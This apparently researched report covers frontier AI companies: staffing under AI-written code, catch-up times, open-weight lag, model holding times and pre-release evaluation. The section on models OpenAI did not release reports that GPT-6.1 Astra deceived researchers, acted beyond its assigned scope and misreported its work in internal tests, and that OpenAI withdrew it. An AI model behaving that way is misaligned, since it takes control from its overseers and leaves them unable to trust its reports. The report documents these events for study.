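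Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026) describes a database of staff, revenue and computing, and a daily archive of the jobs that OpenAI and Anthropic advertise. Unlike the insiders' accounts, such an archive records what a company was looking for before anyone knew which projects would succeed. Job advertisements are much better evidence of a company's plans than of its size, because one advertisement may lead to several hires or none, and companies also hire people without advertising.

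### Whether AI-written code reduces the number of people needed

If AI systems now do much of the programming, building a frontier model might take fewer people than it did in 2022. Almost all the evidence comes from the AI laboratories, mostly from Anthropic, which sells a programming tool and published its main study ten days before its prospectus.

Anthropic claims that, with Claude writing most of its code, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024 (Rai, 2026, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the AI agents employees were directing worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. An agent here is a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. In the research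 departments, the ratio of agent hours to employee hours was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (2026).

Yet Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold over much the same period. The number of technical employees also rose, although their share of the staff fell from 61 to 56 per cent in a year. If their share was still 56 per cent in September 2026, Anthropic had almost 3,000 technical employees, about three times its entire staff at the end of 2024. So far, AI-written code has not let the company reduce its staff. It may have let the company hire fewer people than it otherwise would have, but nobody can observe that directly.

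There is better evidence that Anthropic has changed whom it hires. Junior employees fell from 27 to 9 per cent of its technical hires. About a third of the machine-learning managers it surveyed, and a fifth of the software engineering managers, said they were hiring less because of AI. Their answers are consistent with the hiring records, but the managers were judging their own decisions, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a similar company that didn't use AI.

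The study also compared 192 engineers who started using coding agents with 74 who did not during the same period. The adopters went on to produce much more code. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same people over time, so the result does not simply reflect the best engineers trying the tools first. But the engineers were not assigned at random, and some may have started using agents just as they began a project that required a lot of code.

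More importantly, code is a poor measure of progress on a model. An agent can write ten versions of an experiment where an engineer would have written one, and nine may be useless. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the number of separate code changes per engineer rose about fivefold, but data queries per scientist rose only about threefold and deals per salesperson 1.7-fold. None of these figures measures how many people it takes to produce a model of a given quality. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts revenue per employee at $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, but that depends as much on demand for Claude as on how efficiently Anthropic builds it.

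People still have to check the agents' work. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Managers now look more for independence and judgement when they hire, which may explain why junior hiring fell while total hiring did not.

Anthropic's computing bill includes its own use of Claude. Since April 2026, that use, valued at the prices customers pay, has been worth more each month than the company's spending on staff, excluding stock. Those prices include a profit margin, so the computing cost Anthropic less than that. OpenAI seems to be moving the same way. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. A head count therefore reflects less of the work that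 goes into a model in 2026 than it did in 2022.

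## How fast newcomers caught up

Since 2021 several companies have set out to build a frontier chatbot from scratch, and Google and Meta have each started again after falling behind. Their start and release dates are public, so each attempt gives a rough indication of how long it takes to catch up. The table shows the time from founding or restart to the first model near the frontier, meaning one about as good as GPT-4 or, for later efforts, the leading models of the day.

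| Developer | Start | First public chatbot | First model near the frontier | Lead time | Capital raised by then | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | About 37 months | Over $7 billion, partly pledged | About 300 in late 2023 |
| Inflection | Early 2022 | May 2023 | Inflection-2.5, March 2024 | About 24 months | $1.5 billion | About 70 |
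| Google (restart) | December 2022 | March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, February 2024 | 14 months | Own profits | Over 900 credited |
| xAI | March 2023 | November 2023 | Grok-2, August 2024 | 17 months | Over $6 billion | No good figure |
| Mistral | April 2023 | February 2024 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | 10 months | About $0.5 billion | A few dozen |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | November 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 17 months | Parent fund's money | About 200 |
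| Meta (restart) | June 2025 | Already had one | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 months | Own profits | No good figure |

Some entries are debatable. Inflection and Mistral relied on their own tests to place their models close to GPT-4. xAI's lead time would be four months shorter if counted from when Elon Musk announced the company rather than when he registered it.

Gemini Ultra, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus and Inflection-2.5 all appeared in February or March 2024, about a year after GPT-4, although Anthropic had started in 2021 and Mistral only in April 2023. GPT-4's release date is a much better predictor of when these companies caught up than their founding dates are. GPT-4 showed them what was possible, and no company could have matched it before it existed. Anthropic also took longer partly because it chose to delay releasing Claude, which it had working in 2022.

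The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch AI gives the first GPT-4 about 126 points and GPT-5 150. Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral released a year after its founding, scores 121, roughly level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Mistral had therefore come within a year of the leaders on little money, but it later fell further behind. In May 2025 its Medium 3 model scored 135, twelve points below OpenAI's o3.

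Inflection also dropped out of the competition, losing two of its three founders and most of its staff to Microsoft within weeks of releasing Inflection-2.5.

### Restarts at Google and Meta

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, which Google had announced in May 2021, so Google spent most of that time turning an existing model into a product. Google took longer to match GPT-4. It merged its two AI laboratories in April 2023, announced Gemini that December and released the largest version to customers in February 2024.

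Meta restarted its AI effort after Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many users. The better of the two Llama 4 models on the ECI scored 133, while o3, released the same month, scored 147. In June Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and put him in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with very large pay offers.

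The division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. It scored 155, while the highest score for any model released by then was just under 158, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Meta had closed almost all of a fourteen-point gap in nine months.

Nine months is close to the best case, because few other companies could start from Meta's position. Meta already had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, data centres, several generations of Llama models and billions of users. In 2025 it mainly paid for people and their knowledge of how its competitors worked.

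### xAI and the Colossus build

xAI had no such base in 2023, but Musk could raise money quickly and recruited experienced researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. The company described its first Grok, released to a limited group in November 2023, as the best it could do with two months of training. In May 2024 it raised $6 billion. It trained Grok-2 on about 24,000 H100 chips that it rented from Oracle.

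For the next model, Musk wanted 100,000 H100s in one place. He decided that xAI would build the machine itself, because he thought the company could catch up only by moving faster than every other AI company. xAI took over a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and began work around May 2024. By Musk's account, training started in July, 19 days after the first racks of chips arrived, and the full machine, named Colossus, was running after 122 days. xAI doubled the number of chips in another 92 days.

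xAI built its data center quickly partly because it used an existing factory. The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so the company brought in mobile gas turbines and ran them without air permits, which environmental groups said was illegal. Musk could also draw on his other companies. Tesla supplied large batteries, and he had earlier redirected 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla to his social network, X.

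The 122 days leave out the time needed to secure the chips. Anthropic, by comparison, buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If each chip cost $24,000, the price Yafah Edelman gives, and chips made up 70 per cent of the machine's cost, the first version of Colossus would have cost about $3.4 billion, more than half of what xAI had just raised.

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, a little over nine months after work on Colossus began. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about seventeen times GPT-4's. At 35 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need just under four months for that, which fits Musk's dates. This is only a weak check, because estimates of Grok 3's compute depend partly on what xAI has said about the cluster.

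The extra computing power improved ability less than one might expect. Grok 3 scored 139 on the ECI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a week later, scored 142 with about a tenth of the compute. In July 2025, Grok 4 scored 147, about level with o3. By then xAI was 28 months old and had raised more than $20 billion in shares and debt. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on how companies with little computing power compete, suggests that both Grok models were probably inefficient for their size. A newcomer can save time by spending heavily on hardware, as xAI did, but the spending did not give xAI the methods that its competitors had worked out.

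### DeepSeek's head start

DeepSeek took 17 months from its formal founding to release V3, as long as xAI took to reach Grok-2. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, already owned much of what he needed. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, used machine learning to trade shares and had built its first large computing cluster around 2020. A second, built in 2021, reportedly cost about 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million) and held about 10,000 A100 chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of such chips to China, so a rival founded there in 2023 could not simply have bought the same cluster.

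High-Flyer also had engineers who knew how to run large clusters, and it could pay for research without outside investors. Counting from the first cluster, DeepSeek took nearly five years to reach V3. That probably overstates the time spent on a chatbot, because the fund built the machines at least partly for trading. But anyone who had to assemble the chips and staff first would need more than 17 months.

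DeepSeek released several models during those 17 months. Its first chatbot and a programming model came out in November 2023, followed in May 2024 by V2, a much more efficient model. DeepSeek also published its own methods, including one that reduces the memory a model needs while writing an answer and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less computing power. V3 came out in December 2024, and the company said that training the released model cost $5.6 million.

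A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1. It came out four months after the first public version of o1, which introduced the approach, and performed about as well on some tests. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. R1 also scored slightly above Grok 3 on the ECI with just over a hundredth of the compute. Part of that advantage probably came from reasoning training, which the version of Grok 3 that Epoch AI tested seems to have lacked.

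### Companies that raised billions and released little

A comparison of companies with well-known products leaves out those that have worked quietly for years. The best-funded of these is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that SSI promised "one product: a safe superintelligence", with no releases before then. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field.

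SSI raised its first $1 billion when it was three months old and had ten staff, according to Peers in *What SSI’s $5 Billion Valuation Really Means*. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation. For comparison, Fortune (2025) put xAI's last valuation at about $51 billion that February, when xAI was already selling Grok. The Decoder reports that SSI worked mainly on Google's TPU chips and that even its investors had seen little of the research.

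JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes how Safe Superintelligence (SSI) kept its method private. SSI had about 20 employees and discouraged them from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles. Before entering the office, job candidates had to put their phones in a box that blocks all signals. Sutskever told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the one OpenAI was on.

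In July 2026 Nvidia bought a stake of undisclosed size in SSI. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI said that the money would let it multiply its computing power tenfold within a year, and that its research had become "worth scaling". In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total raised at $7 billion, which implies that Nvidia supplied about $4 billion if nobody else took part. SSI does not appear to have launched the model mentioned in the headline.

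By November 2026, SSI had worked for 29 months without releasing a model, longer than xAI took to reach Grok 4. It is the clearest recent example of long, quiet development. The public knows that SSI exists, who funds it and roughly whose chips it uses, but almost nothing about its method or results.

SSI probably had no finished frontier model for most of that time. Before Nvidia's investment it had raised about $3 billion in two years, less than half of Anthropic's computing bill for 2025. It could have paid for a run the size of Grok 4's, at about $490 million. But if final runs take 10 to 23 per cent of research compute, as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the experiments and the run together would have cost $2 billion to $5 billion. SSI's statement in July also suggests that it had not yet tried its ideas at full size. A different method might need much less computing, though, and outsiders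 could not tell whether SSI had one.

Other newcomers of 2024 to 2026 have raised large sums, mostly on the reputations of their founders. Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 and raised $2 billion within months. Reflection AI raised $2 billion that October. FutureSearch has forecast when six such companies will first have a frontier model. Its median dates are April 2031 for SSI, October 2031 for Reflection AI and January 2032 for Thinking Machines. The dates fall between 2036 and 2039 for Ineffable Intelligence, Discovery Loop and AMI Labs, which are pursuing less established research ideas.

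These are guesses with very wide ranges, but the times they imply are far longer than those of the companies in the table. If SSI reaches the frontier in April 2031, it will have taken almost seven years. FutureSearch's main reason is scale. It expects the best-equipped of the six to have about one gigawatt of computing by the end of 2028, a tenth of what OpenAI is building towards. In 2023 a newcomer could get close to GPT-4 with half a billion dollars, but catching the leaders has since become much more expensive.

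### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

Lead times depend on the starting date chosen. Another way to measure catching up is by how long ago the leaders had a model as good as the followers' best one today. Researchers have measured this gap for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and for Chinese models, which overlap heavily with them. The figures come from Epoch AI, including its collection *Open-weight models*, and from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

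| Models compared with the leaders | Measure | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese | ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight, from Z.ai | AISI's hacking tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, open-weight, from Z.ai | Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

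Epoch AI estimated that in early 2026 the best open-weight model was, on average, four months behind the leading model. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the model then leading was not significantly better. To judge this, it resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated both models' scores, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the repetitions. That standard is lenient, and when Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

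Under the stricter rule, for example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when the Chinese company Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed on 18 November 2025 with 153.5.

Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points in early 2026. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so four months looks like a low estimate of the lag.

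The Chinese figure uses a different rule, which treats models as equal if they are within one point. It also covers a different period and leaves out Meta's Llama models, which were long the leading open-weight models. So the difference between seven months and three or four does not mean Chinese developers are slower than other open-weight developers. The longest gap, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

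Epoch AI gives two reasons why its open-weight figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are unpublished, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. The leading companies also do not always release their best models, so the best public model can be behind the best one that exists. This second problem matters most for secrecy because no public comparison can measure it.

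Government tests give some support to the longer estimates. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like a four-month-old Claude model on short hacking tasks but like a seven-month-old one on longer exercises. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged it probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Hacking is only one skill, so these results don't show how large the general gap is.

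Sources disagree on whether the gap is shrinking. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that it is shrinking drastically, but the ECI lag grew slightly between 2025 and 2026. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for earlier open-weight models. SemiAnalysis argues that the gap moves in cycles, as one company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. If so, the lag looks small when measured just after a follower's release. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) observes that every four to six months a new open-weight model prompts claims that the gap has nearly closed.

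In May 2026, Dario Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, in July, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). This does not refute Amodei, who was talking about a narrower set of abilities, but it shows how much estimates of the gap depend on which abilities are measured.

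### What followers get from the leaders

Newcomers catch up quickly partly because they can draw on earlier experience and published research. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, Mistral's from Google DeepMind and Meta, and Inflection's chief scientist from DeepMind. These lead times do not include their earlier experience. Published papers also described most of the basic methods.

A working product shows competitors that a result is possible, even when the leader keeps the details private. Epoch AI's essay on compute-poor companies cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, with limited public information. Several companies likewise built reasoning models within months of o1's release. But even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release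 might need three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving.

Distillation, or training on a leader's answers, is another shortcut. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of doing this with Claude. Google has complained that one party sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it works. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning to another model.

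DeepSeek's own experiments show what such training can and cannot transfer. The company trained smaller models from the Chinese firm Alibaba on answers from R1:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3 per cent | 71.5 per cent |
| Large copy | 32 billion | 94.3 per cent | 62.1 per cent |
| Small copy | 1.5 billion | 83.9 per cent | 33.8 per cent |

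The small copy kept most of R1's ability in mathematics but little of its ability in science, where random guessing would score 25 per cent. Distillation can therefore make a follower look closer to the leader on some benchmarks than it is overall. A writer at Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company use several times less compute, though probably not the ten times less that many followers would need to catch up, but admits that the evidence is patchy.

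### A range for followers

The record suggests that a well-funded company with experienced staff needs one to two years from founding to build a model near the frontier. A large company that already has chips can restart in nine to fourteen months. Anthropic took three years, the longest in the table, but part of that time passed before GPT-4 existed.

Even this range is probably too short for a typical newcomer. The table lists companies that succeeded at least once and omits many that failed. The start-up Adept raised more than $400 million but had not released a frontier chatbot when Amazon hired its founders in 2024. Quiet companies such as SSI have no lead time to record yet, and leaving them out shortens the average. The starting dates also make companies that prepared beforehand, as DeepSeek did, look faster than they were.

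The one to two years that the followers took are at best a lower limit on the time a company would need to build something nobody has yet shown to be possible. Every company in the table reached the frontier after ChatGPT had proved that people wanted such a product, which also made investors much more willing to fund one. These companies knew roughly which design to use and how much computing it needed, and several had hired people who had already done the work. OpenAI, as the first mover, had to find these things out, and spent years on games and robots before it concentrated on language.

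## How long finished models were held back

A model's holding time, the period from the end of pre-training to public release, can show how long a company keeps its best model to itself. Comparisons of public models cannot show this. Developers rarely publish the date pre-training ended, so for many models outsiders know only the earliest date on which somebody used, tested or announced the model. The time from that date to release is a minimum for the holding time.

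### Holding times since 2019

In the table, D marks a date from the developer or from an evaluator with early access, P marks a date from the press, and I marks an inferred date.

| Model | End of training | Earliest known use, test or announcement | Public release | Holding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Not stated | 14 February 2019 (D) | 5 November 2019 (D) | At least 8.7 months |
| LaMDA | Not stated | May 2021 (D) | March 2023, in Bard (D) | At least 22 months |
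| GPT-3.5 | Early 2022 (D) | No separate date | November 2022, in ChatGPT (D) | 8 to 11 months |
| First Claude | Spring 2022 (D) | No separate date | March 2023 (D) | About 11 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (D) | August 2022 (P) | March 2023 (D) | 6.5 to 7.5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January to April 2024 (I) | No separate date | June 2024 (D) | 2 to 5 months |
| GPT-4o | Not stated | Early March 2024 (D) | 13 May 2024 (D) | At least 2 months |
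| o1-preview | Not stated | 3 September 2024 (D) | 12 September 2024 (D) | At least 9 days |
| GPT-4.5 | September 2024 (I) | No separate date | February 2025 (D) | 5 to 6 months |
| GPT-5 | Not stated | 10 July 2025 (D) | 7 August 2025 (D) | At least 4 weeks |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Not stated | July 2025 (D) | No known release | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos | Not stated | February 2026 (D) | June 2026 (D) | About 4 months |
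| GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | 7 August 2026 (P) | 3 September 2026 (P) | At least 27 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Not stated | Not stated | 9 November 2026 (P) | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not stated | Not stated | 17 November 2026 (P) | Unknown |

miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* gives the dates on which outside testers received GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and spot-checked it. For GPT-6 Astra, the earliest date is the day Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in the unreleased model. The four-month figure for Mythos is Dario Amodei's own, from an October 2026 post on X quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker* on the technology blog Tech Trenches.

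The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends on a single remark by Amodei, who wrote at the end of January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, or between late January and late April 2024. Anthropic released the model that June and an improved version under the same name in October. If Amodei meant the October version, the holding time was six to nine months. The estimate for GPT-4.5 relies on Epoch AI's guess that training ended in September 2024.

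Eight of these models have a usable starting date, counting GPT-2 and LaMDA from their announcements. Their holding times run from 3.5 to 22 months, with a median of about 8, using the midpoint of each range. Without the two inferred cases, the times run from 4 to 22 months and the median rises to about 9. The other reading of Amodei's remark hardly changes the median for all eight.

For four more models, GPT-4o, o1-preview, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, only a minimum holding time is known. The median for all twelve models would fall to about 5 months if these four were all held for close to their minimums, and rise to about 10 if they were all held longer than the first Claude. The evidence therefore only narrows the typical holding time to between five and ten months.

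The long delays came early, which matters more than the overall median. All five models released by March 2023 were held back for at least six and a half months, with a median of 9.5. The three later models with usable dates were held back for about 3.5, 4 and 5.5 months. These suggest that delays are getting shorter, but three cases are too few to establish a trend, especially since two are inferences.

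LaMDA is the least comparable case because Google let some members of the public try it in a limited demonstration in August 2022, and Bard used a smaller version than the one announced in 2021. The GPT-3.5 figure covers only the chat version, since OpenAI sold related models to software developers earlier in 2022.

OpenAI almost certainly held back o1 for far longer than the nine-day minimum. In November 2023, ten months before the release, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had made progress with a project called Q*, which later reports linked to o1. Because that report described a promising research result rather than a finished model, the ten months measure how long the method took to reach the public, not how long OpenAI held back o1.

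### Internal use can begin before training ends

A company can benefit from a model before finishing it. According to Anthropic's safety documents for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, cited in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), staff used early versions of both models before release. Provisional internal use of Opus 4.6 began during late-stage training and spread as work continued. Pistillo also reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, slightly less than the time between the end of its training and that release. For recent models, it may therefore be better to measure the delay from first internal use than from the end of training, but companies seldom give that date.

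A company may release several improved versions of one pre-trained model. Measuring each version's delay from the end of pre-training would make the last one seem to have been held back for a long time, even though the company had only just finished it.

According to Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026, followed it with GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and planned another Astra model for October. A full-size pre-training run alone can take three months or more, so these models probably came from overlapping runs or shared an earlier one. The short intervals between them therefore don't show that any of them was released soon after it was finished.

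### Models that OpenAI did not release

GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, is the clearest case of a company withdrawing a model late. Gangwar writes that OpenAI expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the model did not meet OpenAI's safety standards.

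OpenAI gave a milder explanation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a model that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work could also be called deceptive.

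OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after news of the cancellation. In between, it paused training of its most capable systems and, Bloomberg reports, resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Seven weeks is too short for a new full-size pre-training run, so GPT-6.2 probably uses a pre-trained model that OpenAI already had, perhaps the one behind GPT-6.1, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If it does, customers eventually got most of the withheld work in corrected form.

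OpenAI never set a release date for its olympiad model of July 2025. When it announced the model's gold-medal result, it said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. The model doesn't appear to have come out under its own name since, though later products may have used the same methods.

Other developers soon offered something similar. Google's Gemini reached the gold standard at the same olympiad, and by early August Google had given that version to a small group of mathematicians and a faster, weaker one to paying subscribers. In November 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of a mathematics model that it said had also reached gold on the 2025 problems. Judged by what anyone could download, OpenAI's private lead in this kind of mathematics therefore lasted about four months at most.

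In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, in October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model that the public could not use. Mathematicians could check the results, some of which came with proofs that a computer can verify, but they couldn't test how often the model failed or how much computing each result took. The manuscripts included some of the model's best work, but OpenAI kept the model's method and running cost private. Bloomberg's report on GPT-6.2 Astra does not connect Astra's release with the mathematics model, and it is unclear what became of the mathematics model.

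Anthropic also had finished models waiting at the end of November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause did not cover Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which had come out three weeks earlier. Tech Trenches describes the pause as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic has not named the models, so outsiders cannot say when it began holding them.

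### Why companies wait

The best-documented reason for the early waits is that the models still needed work. That work took up most of OpenAI's wait to release GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these delays were as much a part of development as of secrecy.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version until November because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and other deceptive text. It released a small version at once and larger ones in May and August. When it published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two recent graduates had already published a copy of about the same size, so OpenAI's decision kept a model that large from the public for only about six months.

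Anthropic gives a similar reason for its most recent delays. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, Amodei said that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic held Mythos back from February 2026 until its release in June, but in April it gave a version called Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. Thousands of people outside the company may therefore have benefited from a model that ordinary customers could not use.

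Anthropic held back the first Claude for a less common reason. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, says the company trained the first version in spring 2022 and put safety research ahead of public release. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The company had wanted to avoid speeding up competition, so ChatGPT's success removed much of its reason to wait.

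Google was more worried about its reputation. At a staff meeting in December 2022, executives said the company had more to lose than a start-up if its chatbot gave false answers. This worry may explain much of the 22 months that Google held LaMDA back, since it launched Bard soon after ChatGPT changed its view of the risk.

The cost of serving a model has affected who gets it and in what form, but no case in the table shows it causing a delay of many months. Google chose a smaller version of LaMDA for Bard because it needed less computing power and could serve more people. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Sam Altman said the company had run out of chips, so subscribers to the cheaper plan got the model about a week after those on the most expensive one.

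Security concerns can delay both a model's public release and its use inside the company. They mainly involve the model's weights. A thief who copies them gets the model without paying for its training, and wider use creates more opportunities for theft. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model as well as public releases. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes restricted computing clusters that the company set up to protect its most sensitive models.

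No developer has said that it withheld a model to gain a commercial advantage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies will do so. AI researchers are among the scarcest and most valuable workers a developer employs. A company whose models can do part of their work could use those models to build better ones, which would do still more of it, and so increase its lead. If the company sold the same model, its rivals could use it too. Stix and colleagues think some of the most capable systems may therefore only ever be used inside the company.

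Developers also have strong commercial reasons to release finished models. Anthropic's prospectus calls releasing more capable models essential to attracting customers and increasing revenue (The Indian Express, 2026). Holding a model back also stops being useful once a competitor releases one as good. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos. He claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead at many points for the sake of its mission.

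Both kinds of explanation suit the company that gives them. A developer that held a model back to gain a commercial advantage would have little reason to admit it, and citing safety would make it look better. So the fact that no developer has acknowledged doing this is weak evidence that none has. GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence of a safety motive, because OpenAI withdrew it shortly before its planned launch, lost whatever revenue the model would have earned, and had to admit that the model had behaved badly.

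### Anthropic's delayed training run

A company can also delay a model by starting its training late. In a prospectus filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently decided to delay pre-training of a new frontier model by more than a month so that it could first improve protection against theft of the weights. Five weeks later, Amodei said the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Anthropic would extend it if its security and safety work was not good enough by then. The two statements very probably describe the same training run.

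Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes the delay as a pause in training, but by Amodei's account the run had not begun. Unlike a paused run, a postponed one leaves no partly trained model on the company's computers to hide or steal. The delay adds to the new model's lead time but not to its holding time, which will start only when pre-training ends.

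Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and Mathur reports that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models.

Six weeks is short compared with the holding times in the table, but Amodei argued that it was substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that such delays could postpone revenue and let competitors move ahead.

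Tech Trenches is sceptical because the original November date, the new date and the judgement of when security is good enough all come from Anthropic. It does accept that there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, but the legal risk is better evidence that a delay happened than of exactly how long it was or why it happened. Late chips or a design that needed more testing, for example, would also have given Anthropic a reason to delay, and a reader of the prospectus could not tell if that was the case.

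Outside evaluators may soon provide a better check. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators could see when pre-training starts and perhaps what the earlier plan had been. Whether the public would learn this depends on what they are allowed to publish.

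### How long outside evaluators get

Evaluators who test models before release have long been the main outsiders with direct knowledge of them. The table gives some of the periods on miclchen's list, each of which is either how long the evaluator had access or how long it spent testing.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Reported time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
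| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | 7 days at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
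| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

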